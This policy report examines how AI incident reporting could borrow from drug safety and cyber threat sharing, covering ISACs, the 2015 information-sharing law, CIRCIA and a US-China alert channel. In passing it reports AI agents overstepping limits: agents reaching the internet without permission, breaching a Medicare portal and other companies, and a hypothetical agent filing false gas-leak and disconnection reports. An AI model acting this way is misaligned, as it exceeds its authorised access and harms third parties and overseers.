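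Alerts go out under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of handling labels that security teams use worldwide. Recipients may not share a red item with anyone else. They may share an amber item with colleagues and clients who need it, or only with colleagues if the label says "strict". A green item may go to others in the same community but not to the public, and a clear item may go to anyone. The sender chooses the label, so recipients know at once how far the sender will let them share the item. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services who receives an AI incident report has to work out from the statute who else may see it.

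FS-ISAC proved useful in September 2012, when attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic until customers could not log in. The centre raised its threat level for the sector, and early victims passed on technical details that helped later targets filter the traffic. US prosecutors eventually charged seven Iranians over attacks on 46 companies, most of them in finance. Conditions for sharing were unusually good because every victim could see that it was under attack, the attackers moved from one bank to the next, and each bank had staff who could use the information the same day. The fire departments that received false gas-leak reports from the hypothetical AI agent would have had none of these advantages.

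### Why members hold back

A bank that reports an attack mostly helps other banks. It has already suffered the damage, and reporting takes analysts' and lawyers' time and could reveal its weakness to customers, regulators or rivals.

In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's economic model (*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, 2003), firms that share information can reach the same level of security for less money, because each learns from the others' security spending. But each firm does better still by receiving reports and withholding its own. Without some further incentive to contribute, firms free-ride on one another and the group invests too little in security.

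As a simplified example, suppose two banks each want as much protection as $3 million of their own security work would buy. If a bank shares its findings, half of what it spends also protects the other bank.

| | Bank A spends | Bank B spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Both share | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Only Bank B shares | $1.5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |

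When both banks share, each spends $2 million on its own work and gets another $1 million worth from its rival. If Bank A stops sharing, Bank B must do all the work itself, which takes $3 million. Bank A still benefits from half of that work, so it cuts its own spending to $1.5 million. Bank B now gains nothing by sharing, so it will probably stop too, and both will end up spending $3 million.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more in more competitive industries. Neither model measures how much firms share in practice, or captures well the effect of personal ties. Security staff at rival banks have often known one another for years and notice who never contributes, so a small group can probably police itself. In a centre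 with thousands of members, a firm can pay its fee, read every alert and share nothing without anyone objecting.

### Legal protection and its lapses

Congress tried to make sharing less risky for companies with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. The Act gives legal protections to companies that share threat indicators and defensive measures as it prescribes. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability, exemption from freedom of information requests and a guarantee that sharing does not waive legal privilege. The Act also lets competitors exchange this information for security purposes without breaking antitrust law, and it generally bars regulators from using what a company shares to take action against that company's lawful activities.

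In return, a company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. To be fully protected from lawsuits when it shares with the government, it normally has to go through the Department of Homeland Security, which gives it a reason to use one federal entry point. The Act protects only the sharing, so customers can still sue a bank for the careless security that let the attackers in.

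The Act would probably cover a developer that told its competitors how an agent had broken into a server. It fits other AI failures badly, because it concerns threats to the security of information systems. If an agent reports an imaginary gas leak through a public web form, it hasn't defeated any security control, and a lawyer might well advise the developer that the Act does not protect discussing the incident with competitors.

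Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 as a government shutdown began. Companies went without its protections for six weeks, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. The Act lapsed again at the end of January 2026. On 3 February, President Trump signed a renewal that applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a further extension to 11 December 2026.

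Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the Act to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend the Act for another short period (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

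The first lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on data sharing, according to Computer Weekly. This is weak evidence that companies can do without the protections, because they had good reason to expect Congress to restore them, and agreements between ISAC members stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that without the authorisations, exchange between companies might collapse, along with the market for some security services. It says the government's automated exchange could survive, because the Department of Homeland Security was already building it under older powers.

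### What auditors found in the government's exchange

That exchange, called Automated Indicator Sharing, began in 2016 and is free to join. A participant's computer sends in an indicator, the government's system removes personal information, and other participants' computers can receive the indicator within minutes. Human analysts do much less than at FS-ISAC.

The department's inspector general reported in 2017 that the information in the exchange lacked the quality and context that defenders needed. An entry might contain only an internet address, with no indication of which attack it was linked to or how confident the sender was. A bank that blocked every such address would eventually block some of its own customers.

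In 2024 the inspector general found that use of the exchange had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. Between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%. A major federal contributor had stopped sending indicators because of security concerns, and CISA, which runs the exchange, had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The next audit, in 2025, found that sharing had recovered sharply in 2024 but still depended on a small number of contributors.

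The 2015 Act was in force throughout the decline, so a lack of legal protection can't explain it. The number of indicators shared fell much further than membership because a few participants had supplied most of them. An AI incident pool would have the same weakness if one careful developer supplied most of its reports. If that developer left, the drop in total reports would look like a sudden improvement in safety.

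The audits can't show how many warnings were lost because of the decline. A million outdated addresses are less useful than one clear explanation of a new technique, and some participants may have moved to an ISAC or a commercial service that suited them better. The inspector general measured activity and usefulness to participants, but nobody has counted the attacks that the exchange prevented or failed to prevent.

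### How little threat feeds overlap

Many companies also pay for threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared the feeds of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap. For 22 hacking groups that both vendors said they tracked, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators matched. If each feed had covered most of the dangerous addresses and files, the two would have shared many entries. Indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second an average of about a month after the first.

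*Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis* (Metcalf and Spring, 2015) found the same pattern in different lists of suspicious internet addresses and domain names from 2012 to mid-2014. At least 82% of the internet addresses and 96% of the domain names appeared on only one list.

A company with one feed therefore lacks most of what the other feeds contain, and for some indicators it could have had a warning weeks earlier. Its supplier may still know about the attackers, however. A hacking group can easily use 1,000 internet addresses in a month. If one vendor lists 30 of them and another lists a different 30, their lists don't overlap, even though both vendors know about the group. Overlap is also low because vendors watch different customers and regions, and because a mistaken entry usually appears in only one feed.

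Capture-recapture gives misleading results here for the same reason. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 addresses and have 30 in common. The formula gives a total of about 33,000 malicious addresses (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30). But if one vendor mainly protects European banks and the other American hospitals, they would share few addresses even if each had found nearly everything aimed at its own customers. The estimate would then be far too high.

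*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared feeds with an outside record, the traffic sent to a large block of unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact such addresses, so the traffic comes largely from machines scanning the internet for targets. Together, the feeds that listed scanning machines contained fewer than 2% of those that reached the block. This is stronger evidence that coverage is poor, although some of the missing machines were probably too insignificant or short-lived to be worth listing.

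Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, who seemed less concerned about gaps in coverage than about using their analysts' scarce time well. Pooling ten feeds would give those analysts far more entries to sort through. An AI incident office would also have to choose between wider coverage and saving its analysts' time. Two incident registers with no entries in common might still record the same fault, one through the false gas leak in Ohio and the other through the false food poisoning in New York. Comparing the registers entry by entry would miss the connection, so somebody would have to compare causes.

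### Forty-five federal reporting rules

US companies also have to report many cyber incidents to the government. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security published a count of federal reporting requirements by the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, a group of federal agencies. The council found 45 in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed.

Deadlines, definitions and forms for reporting cyber incidents all vary. A bank has 36 hours to notify its main federal regulator of a serious incident, while a hospital may have up to 60 days to report a large leak of patient data. An electricity or water utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies. A panel convened by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, heard this again in 2026 (Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*).

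The count of 45 measures duplicated effort and is little evidence of missed attacks. When a utility reports the same break-in to four agencies, more officials know about it than if the law had named only one. But staff have to fill in forms when they should be restoring power, and each agency gets a slightly different account, which makes the reports harder to combine. The council recommended a common definition of a reportable incident, a common form and a standard deadline of 72 hours.

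CIRCIA, the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, is supposed to bring the reports together. It requires operators to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Once the rule takes effect, any other federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. An operator can avoid reporting twice if its report to another agency is substantially similar and that agency has a sharing agreement with CISA. Lawmakers therefore left the bank regulators and the health department in place, and made agencies rather than victims responsible for passing reports on.

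This design is still untested more than four years after Congress passed the law. CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 and then set a target of September 2026. Its final rule has gone to the White House budget office, the last stage before publication, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Important details were still uncertain that month, according to Poireault's *US* (2026).

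CISA has meanwhile improved its existing voluntary form by adding questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, Mascellino reported. If two victims choose the same technique, an analyst can match their reports even if they describe the attacks in different words. No catalogue of AI failures is as widely used by the bodies that receive AI incident reports.

### The proposed sharing centre for AI

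The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that the Department of Homeland Security run an AI-ISAC to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. It would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That could be an advantage, because the centre might receive reports from both industries if driverless taxis and medical scanners shared a vulnerable component.

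The proposal moved slowly. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in February 2026 that it was a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still deciding how to divide leadership between government and industry, and they did not want to copy something that companies already had. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's sharing centre, had raised a similar concern in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The concern has some force, because existing centres already have members who trust them, and adding a second centre would mean that a bank whose AI system was attacked had to decide which one to tell. However, IT-ISAC also has an interest in avoiding a competitor.

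In July the White House (2026) launched a different channel, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It gathers reports of software vulnerabilities from government and industry, uses advanced AI to help rank them, and coordinates repairs. It was already receiving reports when the White House announced it, and the announcement does not mention the AI-ISAC. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Gold Eagle should help to find flaws in software, including some that AI models discover, but it has no obvious place for a report that an agent has deceived its developer.

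CISA's part in federal AI work has become less clear. The agency had no visible role when President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). A month later, experts said the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). CISA did, however, help write the October practices on control incidents. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026, relaying Reuters). An AI-ISAC could have been collecting such reports by then.

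### The developers' own agreement

The largest American developers already have a private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three categories of information that the agreement covers:

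- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who might attack and how;
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents. This restriction and legal arrangements on intellectual property and antitrust address some of the reasons a company might withhold information.

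Almost all the evidence that members use the channel comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had supported improvements to their models. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes in biology and cyber security. The update does not give the number of items shared, in total or by company, or any example of a danger that one member learned about from another. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six members contribute or some only read what others share.

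Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that were extracting results from their models in breach of their terms of service. The economic theory would predict sharing in this case, because all three companies were losing something to the same outsiders. A developer has much less to gain from reporting its own agent's escape, and doing so gives its rivals embarrassing information about it.

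The public record does not show whether anyone sent a warning through the channel before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been a party to the agreement for over a year when its staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026. The agreement lists model autonomy as a capability of concern, so it arguably covered what they had seen. But the staff on call in June did not think the behaviour was serious enough to stop the test, so they are unlikely to have alerted five competitors. Hugging Face could not have received an alert under the agreement because it was not a member.

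The Forum argues that near misses and other early signs belong in voluntary channels like its own, and that mandatory reporting should cover precisely defined, more serious events. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members are the companies that a broader duty would bind, so its argument should be treated with caution, but the concern is reasonable and the 2015 Act reflects it too. However, companies have often shared little voluntarily when the burden of contributing outweighs the benefit, as it does for near misses at AI developers.

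The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a hearing in June 2026 that he had joined because the public and policymakers would need credible channels for information about AI risks. He also confirmed that the Forum's exchange is private (Meserole (2026)). The Forum intends to try sharing with other frontier developers first and is exploring what it could share with governments. Even then, the exchange would not include the firm that built the landlords' agent or any office that received one of the agent's false reports.

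## Which features of drug and cyber reporting would suit AI incidents

Drug companies must by law report suspected harm, and cyber security networks can pass a warning between rivals within minutes. A system for AI incidents would probably need both features. It would also need figures on how much people use each product, which neither drug nor cyber reports normally contain.

| | Medicines | Cyber security |
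|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Drug companies; doctors in many countries volunteer | Nobody in the sharing centres; separate laws oblige banks, hospitals and others to tell regulators |
| What they report | A suspected reaction in one patient | Traces of an attack, sometimes with an account of how it worked |
| Who sees it | The national centre, then the global database | Other members, within limits that the sender sets |
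| Speed | Usually 15 days for serious cases | Minutes for automated sharing; 36 hours to 60 days for some legal notices |
| Denominator | Absent from reports; some regulators get it from health records | None |
| Confidentiality | Public versions omit the patient's identity | The sender can stay anonymous and labels each item |
| What follows | Experts assess the signal; regulators may add a warning or suspend the product | Members block the attack; nobody has to investigate its cause |

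### How AI incidents differ

A medicine keeps its name and ingredients for decades, while a developer may update an AI model every few weeks. Suppose the landlords' agent sends six false complaints in a year, and its developer releases six versions in that time. An analyst who treats each version as a new product will have about one report on each and probably notice nothing, just like an office that receives a sixth of the national total. It would be better to keep the reports together, record the version on each, and check both the total and the count for each version.

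A bad update can reach every customer on the same day, so the 15 days that drug companies get to report a problem would often be too long. If an update makes an agent file a false complaint once in 50,000 tasks, and customers run 100,000 tasks a day, the agent will have filed 30 false complaints after 15 days, compared with six after 72 hours. Repairs can also be faster than in cyber security, where each bank has to block an attack for itself. One AI developer can withdraw an update for everybody, as OpenAI did with a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, so the most urgent warning only has to reach that developer. A lasting repair may be harder, because AI failures are probabilistic and, as Wei and Heim note, developers can't fix them in the model as easily as they can patch a security flaw.

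A few AI developers hold most of the logs, whereas drug reports start with many thousands of doctors. Legally requiring those developers to report could produce the number of failures and the number of tasks for each version. But relying on so few sources is risky, as the decline of the federal cyber exchange between 2020 and 2022 showed.

Developers also may not hear from the people their products harm. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products, in which 81% of people with a problem had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A landlord would probably complain to the firm that sold the agent, so the firm should be required to pass complaints on.

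Open-weight models have no central operator to report incidents. According to Matias and Zhang, by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Cyber reporting suits these models better because a victim can report the traces of an attack without knowing who made the attacking AI, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

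### What researchers propose

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether its purpose is learning or accountability;
- who files reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, rights or security;
- how close to harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next.

One comparison covered US systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cyber security, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine industries use official or industry systems as well as independent databases.

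One of Wei and Heim's main arguments is for collecting near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents followed a similar pattern, a law limited to death and serious injury would miss more than 99% of them. But a low reporting threshold can overwhelm the recipient with useless reports. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their comparison shows how such systems work but not how often attempts to build one fail.

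*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. The paper reports that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. The compulsory channel would probably receive nothing about the landlords' agent, but the restaurant owner could use the public one. Dixon and Frase also want an independent board to investigate the causes of significant incidents. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill for a federal board with a narrower task, investigating AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI.

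GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026, after the summer's breaches. It said reporting laws should cover near misses, and also models during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers should preserve specified data, and it should be easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Regulators should try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan repairs, with follow-up checks and lessons for the whole industry.

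The first two changes would probably have made OpenAI's observations from May and June 2026 reportable. Better tracing would have helped the volunteers who searched the web for posts by rogue agents. Preserving data matters because a developer may delete the relevant logs after 30 days.

Arnold and Llerena focus on what happens after a report arrives. A report that stays in a state agency with little authority costs almost as much as one that reaches somebody who can act on it. They therefore want states to share reports with governors, legislatures and the federal government, and the United States to share selected information with close allies. Companies exposed to the same flaw should hear about it too. They criticise state laws that restrict sharing developers' assessments of internal use, because those documents may contain the information most relevant to national security.

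To keep wider reporting manageable, they suggest that companies send a brief notice at first and a full report after the emergency, with regular summaries for less urgent events. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. This conflicts with early detection, because a combined, anonymised report may omit the version, date and trigger that an analyst needs to connect two events.

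*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (OECD, 2025) proposes a common template with 29 criteria, including when and where the incident happened, what harm it did, and which model and task were involved. Countries can adapt the template to their own laws. California's SB 53 requires only four items in a report. A longer form makes reports easier to match only if people complete it, and many drug reports still lack detail.

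### Three designs and one near miss

Suppose a repair form fails to load in Ohio one January, so the landlords' AI agent uses the gas company's disconnection form instead and asks the company to cut off an occupied apartment building. A clerk thinks the request is odd, phones the landlord and cancels it. The week before, an agent built on another American developer's model asked a Dutch utility to disconnect a care home, and a technician stopped the disconnection. Nobody is hurt in either case, and neither utility knows that software sent the request.

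The law could name a single national office to receive reports of all AI incidents. Wei and Heim describe a comparable arrangement at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of many kinds of incident and forwards each to the agencies responsible. A single office would have some value because companies would know where to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that when an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox.

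In the gas case, the landlord complains to the firm that sold the agent. If the law covers near misses and requires the firm to pass complaints to the developer, the developer finds the request in its logs and reports it within, say, 72 hours. The central office could also learn of the Dutch case, because an American law can require a developer to report events abroad. An analyst who has both reports may well notice that the cases are similar.

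This design fails if the reporting threshold excludes near misses, or if neither developer links a complaint to its model. It also depends heavily on one office's judgement. An overloaded analyst could dismiss a real warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, and no second reader would correct the mistake.

Existing offices could keep their powers and continue to receive reports separately, but use the same form and give each event a single number. The firm that sold the agent would file first, receive a number and send it to the developer and the gas company, which would quote it in their own reports. Analysts could then tell that the three reports describe one event without guessing from similar wording.

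The care home case has a different number because it is a different event, so the connection has to be found through the template. If both forms have a field for the trigger, and both entries record that a page failed to load and the agent used another form, a search of that field will find the pair. This design is probably the easiest to adopt because no office loses authority. But someone must be assigned to search, and confidentiality rules must let that person see the field in both countries' files. The identifier also fails if the developer and the gas company each file without knowing that the other has, and receive two numbers for one event.

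**Federated queries.** Developers could keep their logs and answer questions about them, as insurers do for the US drug regulator. Suppose the Dutch regulator discovers that an agent sent the care home request. It asks three developers how often in the past 90 days an agent found that a page had failed and then submitted an official form its instructions hadn't mentioned. One developer finds 30 cases in 3 million tasks, another finds 40 in 2 million and the third finds none in 5 million.

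These answers would be far more informative than two incident reports because they reveal 70 events, most of them previously unreported, and give rates of 10 and 20 per million tasks. If the third developer's logs are complete, the rule of three puts its rate below about 0.6 per million, so its engineers may know how to prevent the fault.

However, a federated query can't begin until somebody suspects a particular fault. It also misses open-weight models and customers whose logs the developer doesn't keep. Each company checks its own records, so a count of zero may only mean that the company searched carelessly. Auditors could rerun a sample of queries to test the answers. Federated queries would work best alongside one of the other designs, because people could use incident reports to identify a suspected fault and then query the logs to check for it.

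### Candour or accountability

A safe harbour limits the legal consequences of what a company reports about itself. Supporters usually point to aviation's voluntary scheme, which NASA runs for the regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. Wei and Heim write that the scheme had received more than 2 million reports since 1975 and revealed hazards that other sources missed.

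A similar scheme for American railways, also run by NASA, has struggled. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. This suggests that legal protection isn't enough to ensure candid reporting, though it may be necessary. Wei and Heim think an AI scheme could struggle too. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data, and the industry has almost none of the labour unions that help to run some of aviation's other schemes.

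There is also evidence that accountability helps. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

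The record of voluntary disclosure in 2026 is also poor. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They add that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Supporters of accountability see this as evidence that whoever receives reports needs the power to demand more, but a company lawyer might conclude that it is safer to report nothing unless the law clearly requires it.

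The White House has moved between these positions. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of a government liability shield for AI companies, telling them "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October, the administration was relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

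On 12 November the administration's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer for companies that report critical security incidents. An anonymous official said the old standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information, according to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

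The administration does not appear to have published this advice, and the official statement was vaguer. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that members discussed options to help critical infrastructure operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) stresses that these were possible approaches, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection.

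A presidential memorandum followed in December. It gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing liability, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. This is a deadline for agencies, whereas the 12 months in the November advice is how long companies are protected. The memorandum covers incidents that no law requires a company to disclose, and an official said companies would remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat, according to 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a Korean article that relays Bloomberg.

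Even a generous version of this policy would remove only some of the reasons developers have for not reporting incidents. Federal agencies can promise to limit their own enforcement, but they can't bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing. Because the policy concerns cyber threats, a developer that reported an incident involving false gas-leak calls might get no protection.

A narrower safe harbour could partly satisfy both sides. Regulators could promise not to fine a company based on its own prompt report of a near miss, while still punishing harm, concealment and failure to repair the fault. Wei and Heim find general agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt. GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot, because nobody knows whether AI companies would respond. A good measure of success would be how many dangers regulators learned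 about only because of the protection.

### One federal regime or several

Supporters of a single federal regime expect it to give one office a complete picture and to cost less, but the cost argument is weak for incident reporting. In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump objected that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" is especially hard on start-ups (Federal Register, 2025), but California's reporting duty applies only to companies that train models on an enormous scale. Preparing three similar reports for three states should cost such a company little compared with investigating the incident.

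A national office would have a stronger advantage in expertise. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead when an incident threatens national security, because states often lack the resources, knowledge and political legitimacy to do so. A federal law could also cover events that no state law covers, such as near misses, and the office could compare reports of them with reports about cars and medical devices.

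Separate authorities can correct one another's mistakes, as they did after the Cruise crash of 2023. Several reporting channels can also add to the evidence, as they do for collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other wildlife. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of these collisions are reported. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. Using several channels works here because all the reports end up in one database.

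States can also try different rules and compare the results. Kesari could estimate the effect of the encryption loophole because some states had closed it and others hadn't. From January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours while California allows 15 days, so researchers may learn whether the shorter deadline brings earlier warnings or just less informative reports. A national rule adopted everywhere at once would make such a comparison much harder.

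Having several authorities receive reports also provides some protection if one of them is weak or under political pressure. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid asking for incident reports that could damage its reputation. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The article does not show that anyone suppressed an incident report, but it does show how a single federal recipient could come under the influence of an administration with a political interest in how safe AI appears.

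Having several offices receive reports adds less protection than it might seem to, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same way. An event that falls below one state's threshold will usually fall below all three. A state that required reports of near misses would add more protection than a fourth state that copied the existing definition.

Congress has tried several times to pre-empt state AI laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. The House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the provision was later removed from the bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). That November, Republicans tried and failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

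Because an executive order can't repeal state laws, the December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to evaluate them. Commerce had not publicly met that deadline by 7 April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). In March the White House had asked Congress to replace state rules with a national standard. In *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues say the proposal gives few details and leaves possible trade-offs unresolved.

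Around the start of June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a more specific proposal, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). According to the law firm Haug Partners, the draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to report safety incidents to a federal system and submit to audits, with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation overseeing both.

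At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described American reporting requirements as based largely on state rules, with the New York and Illinois laws due to take effect at the beginning of 2027. If Congress creates a federal reporting duty, it could set one form and one deadline without making the federal government the only recipient. There is a precedent for sharing reports in the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, which requires other federal agencies to pass cyber reports to CISA. A federal AI office could similarly be required to send copies of incident reports to the states, whose officials could then investigate warnings that federal officials had ignored.

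## What rival states can tell each other about AI incidents

American law can't make a laboratory in Hangzhou report what its models do there. The United States will learn of such incidents only if the laboratory or the Chinese government chooses to disclose them, and China likewise depends on voluntary American disclosure. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could bring quick news of a disaster, but older arrangements between rivals suggest that it will reveal little about small, repeated failures unless the two sides also exchange routine reports.

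### What the two governments agreed

President Trump and President Xi decided in Beijing in May to start official talks on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao, deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had held no such talks since May 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side in mid-September, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Officials then met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News). The two countries agreed to open the channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September.

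*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate statements that the two governments published. Both promised a bilateral communication channel for incidents, but they described the talks differently. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", which would allow an earlier meeting. China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026".

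The difference between "SI" and "AI" may be only political, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the official Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI". Still, if a small, ordinary model crashed a payment system, an official who didn't want to report it could argue that it wasn't an "SI incident".

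Neither version defines an incident, names an office to receive alerts, sets a deadline or lists what an alert should contain. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development and meant for serious incidents involving each country's own models. Five days later, the same outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

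Making each country responsible for alerts about its own models would leave some incidents unreported. American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and the US government was considering limits on this in July (Quartz, 2026). Suppose such a model, running on a hospital's own computers in Ohio, wiped the hospital's records. China would be expected to send the alert, but only the hospital would know what had happened. The channel would therefore have to carry questions and complaints as well as alerts.

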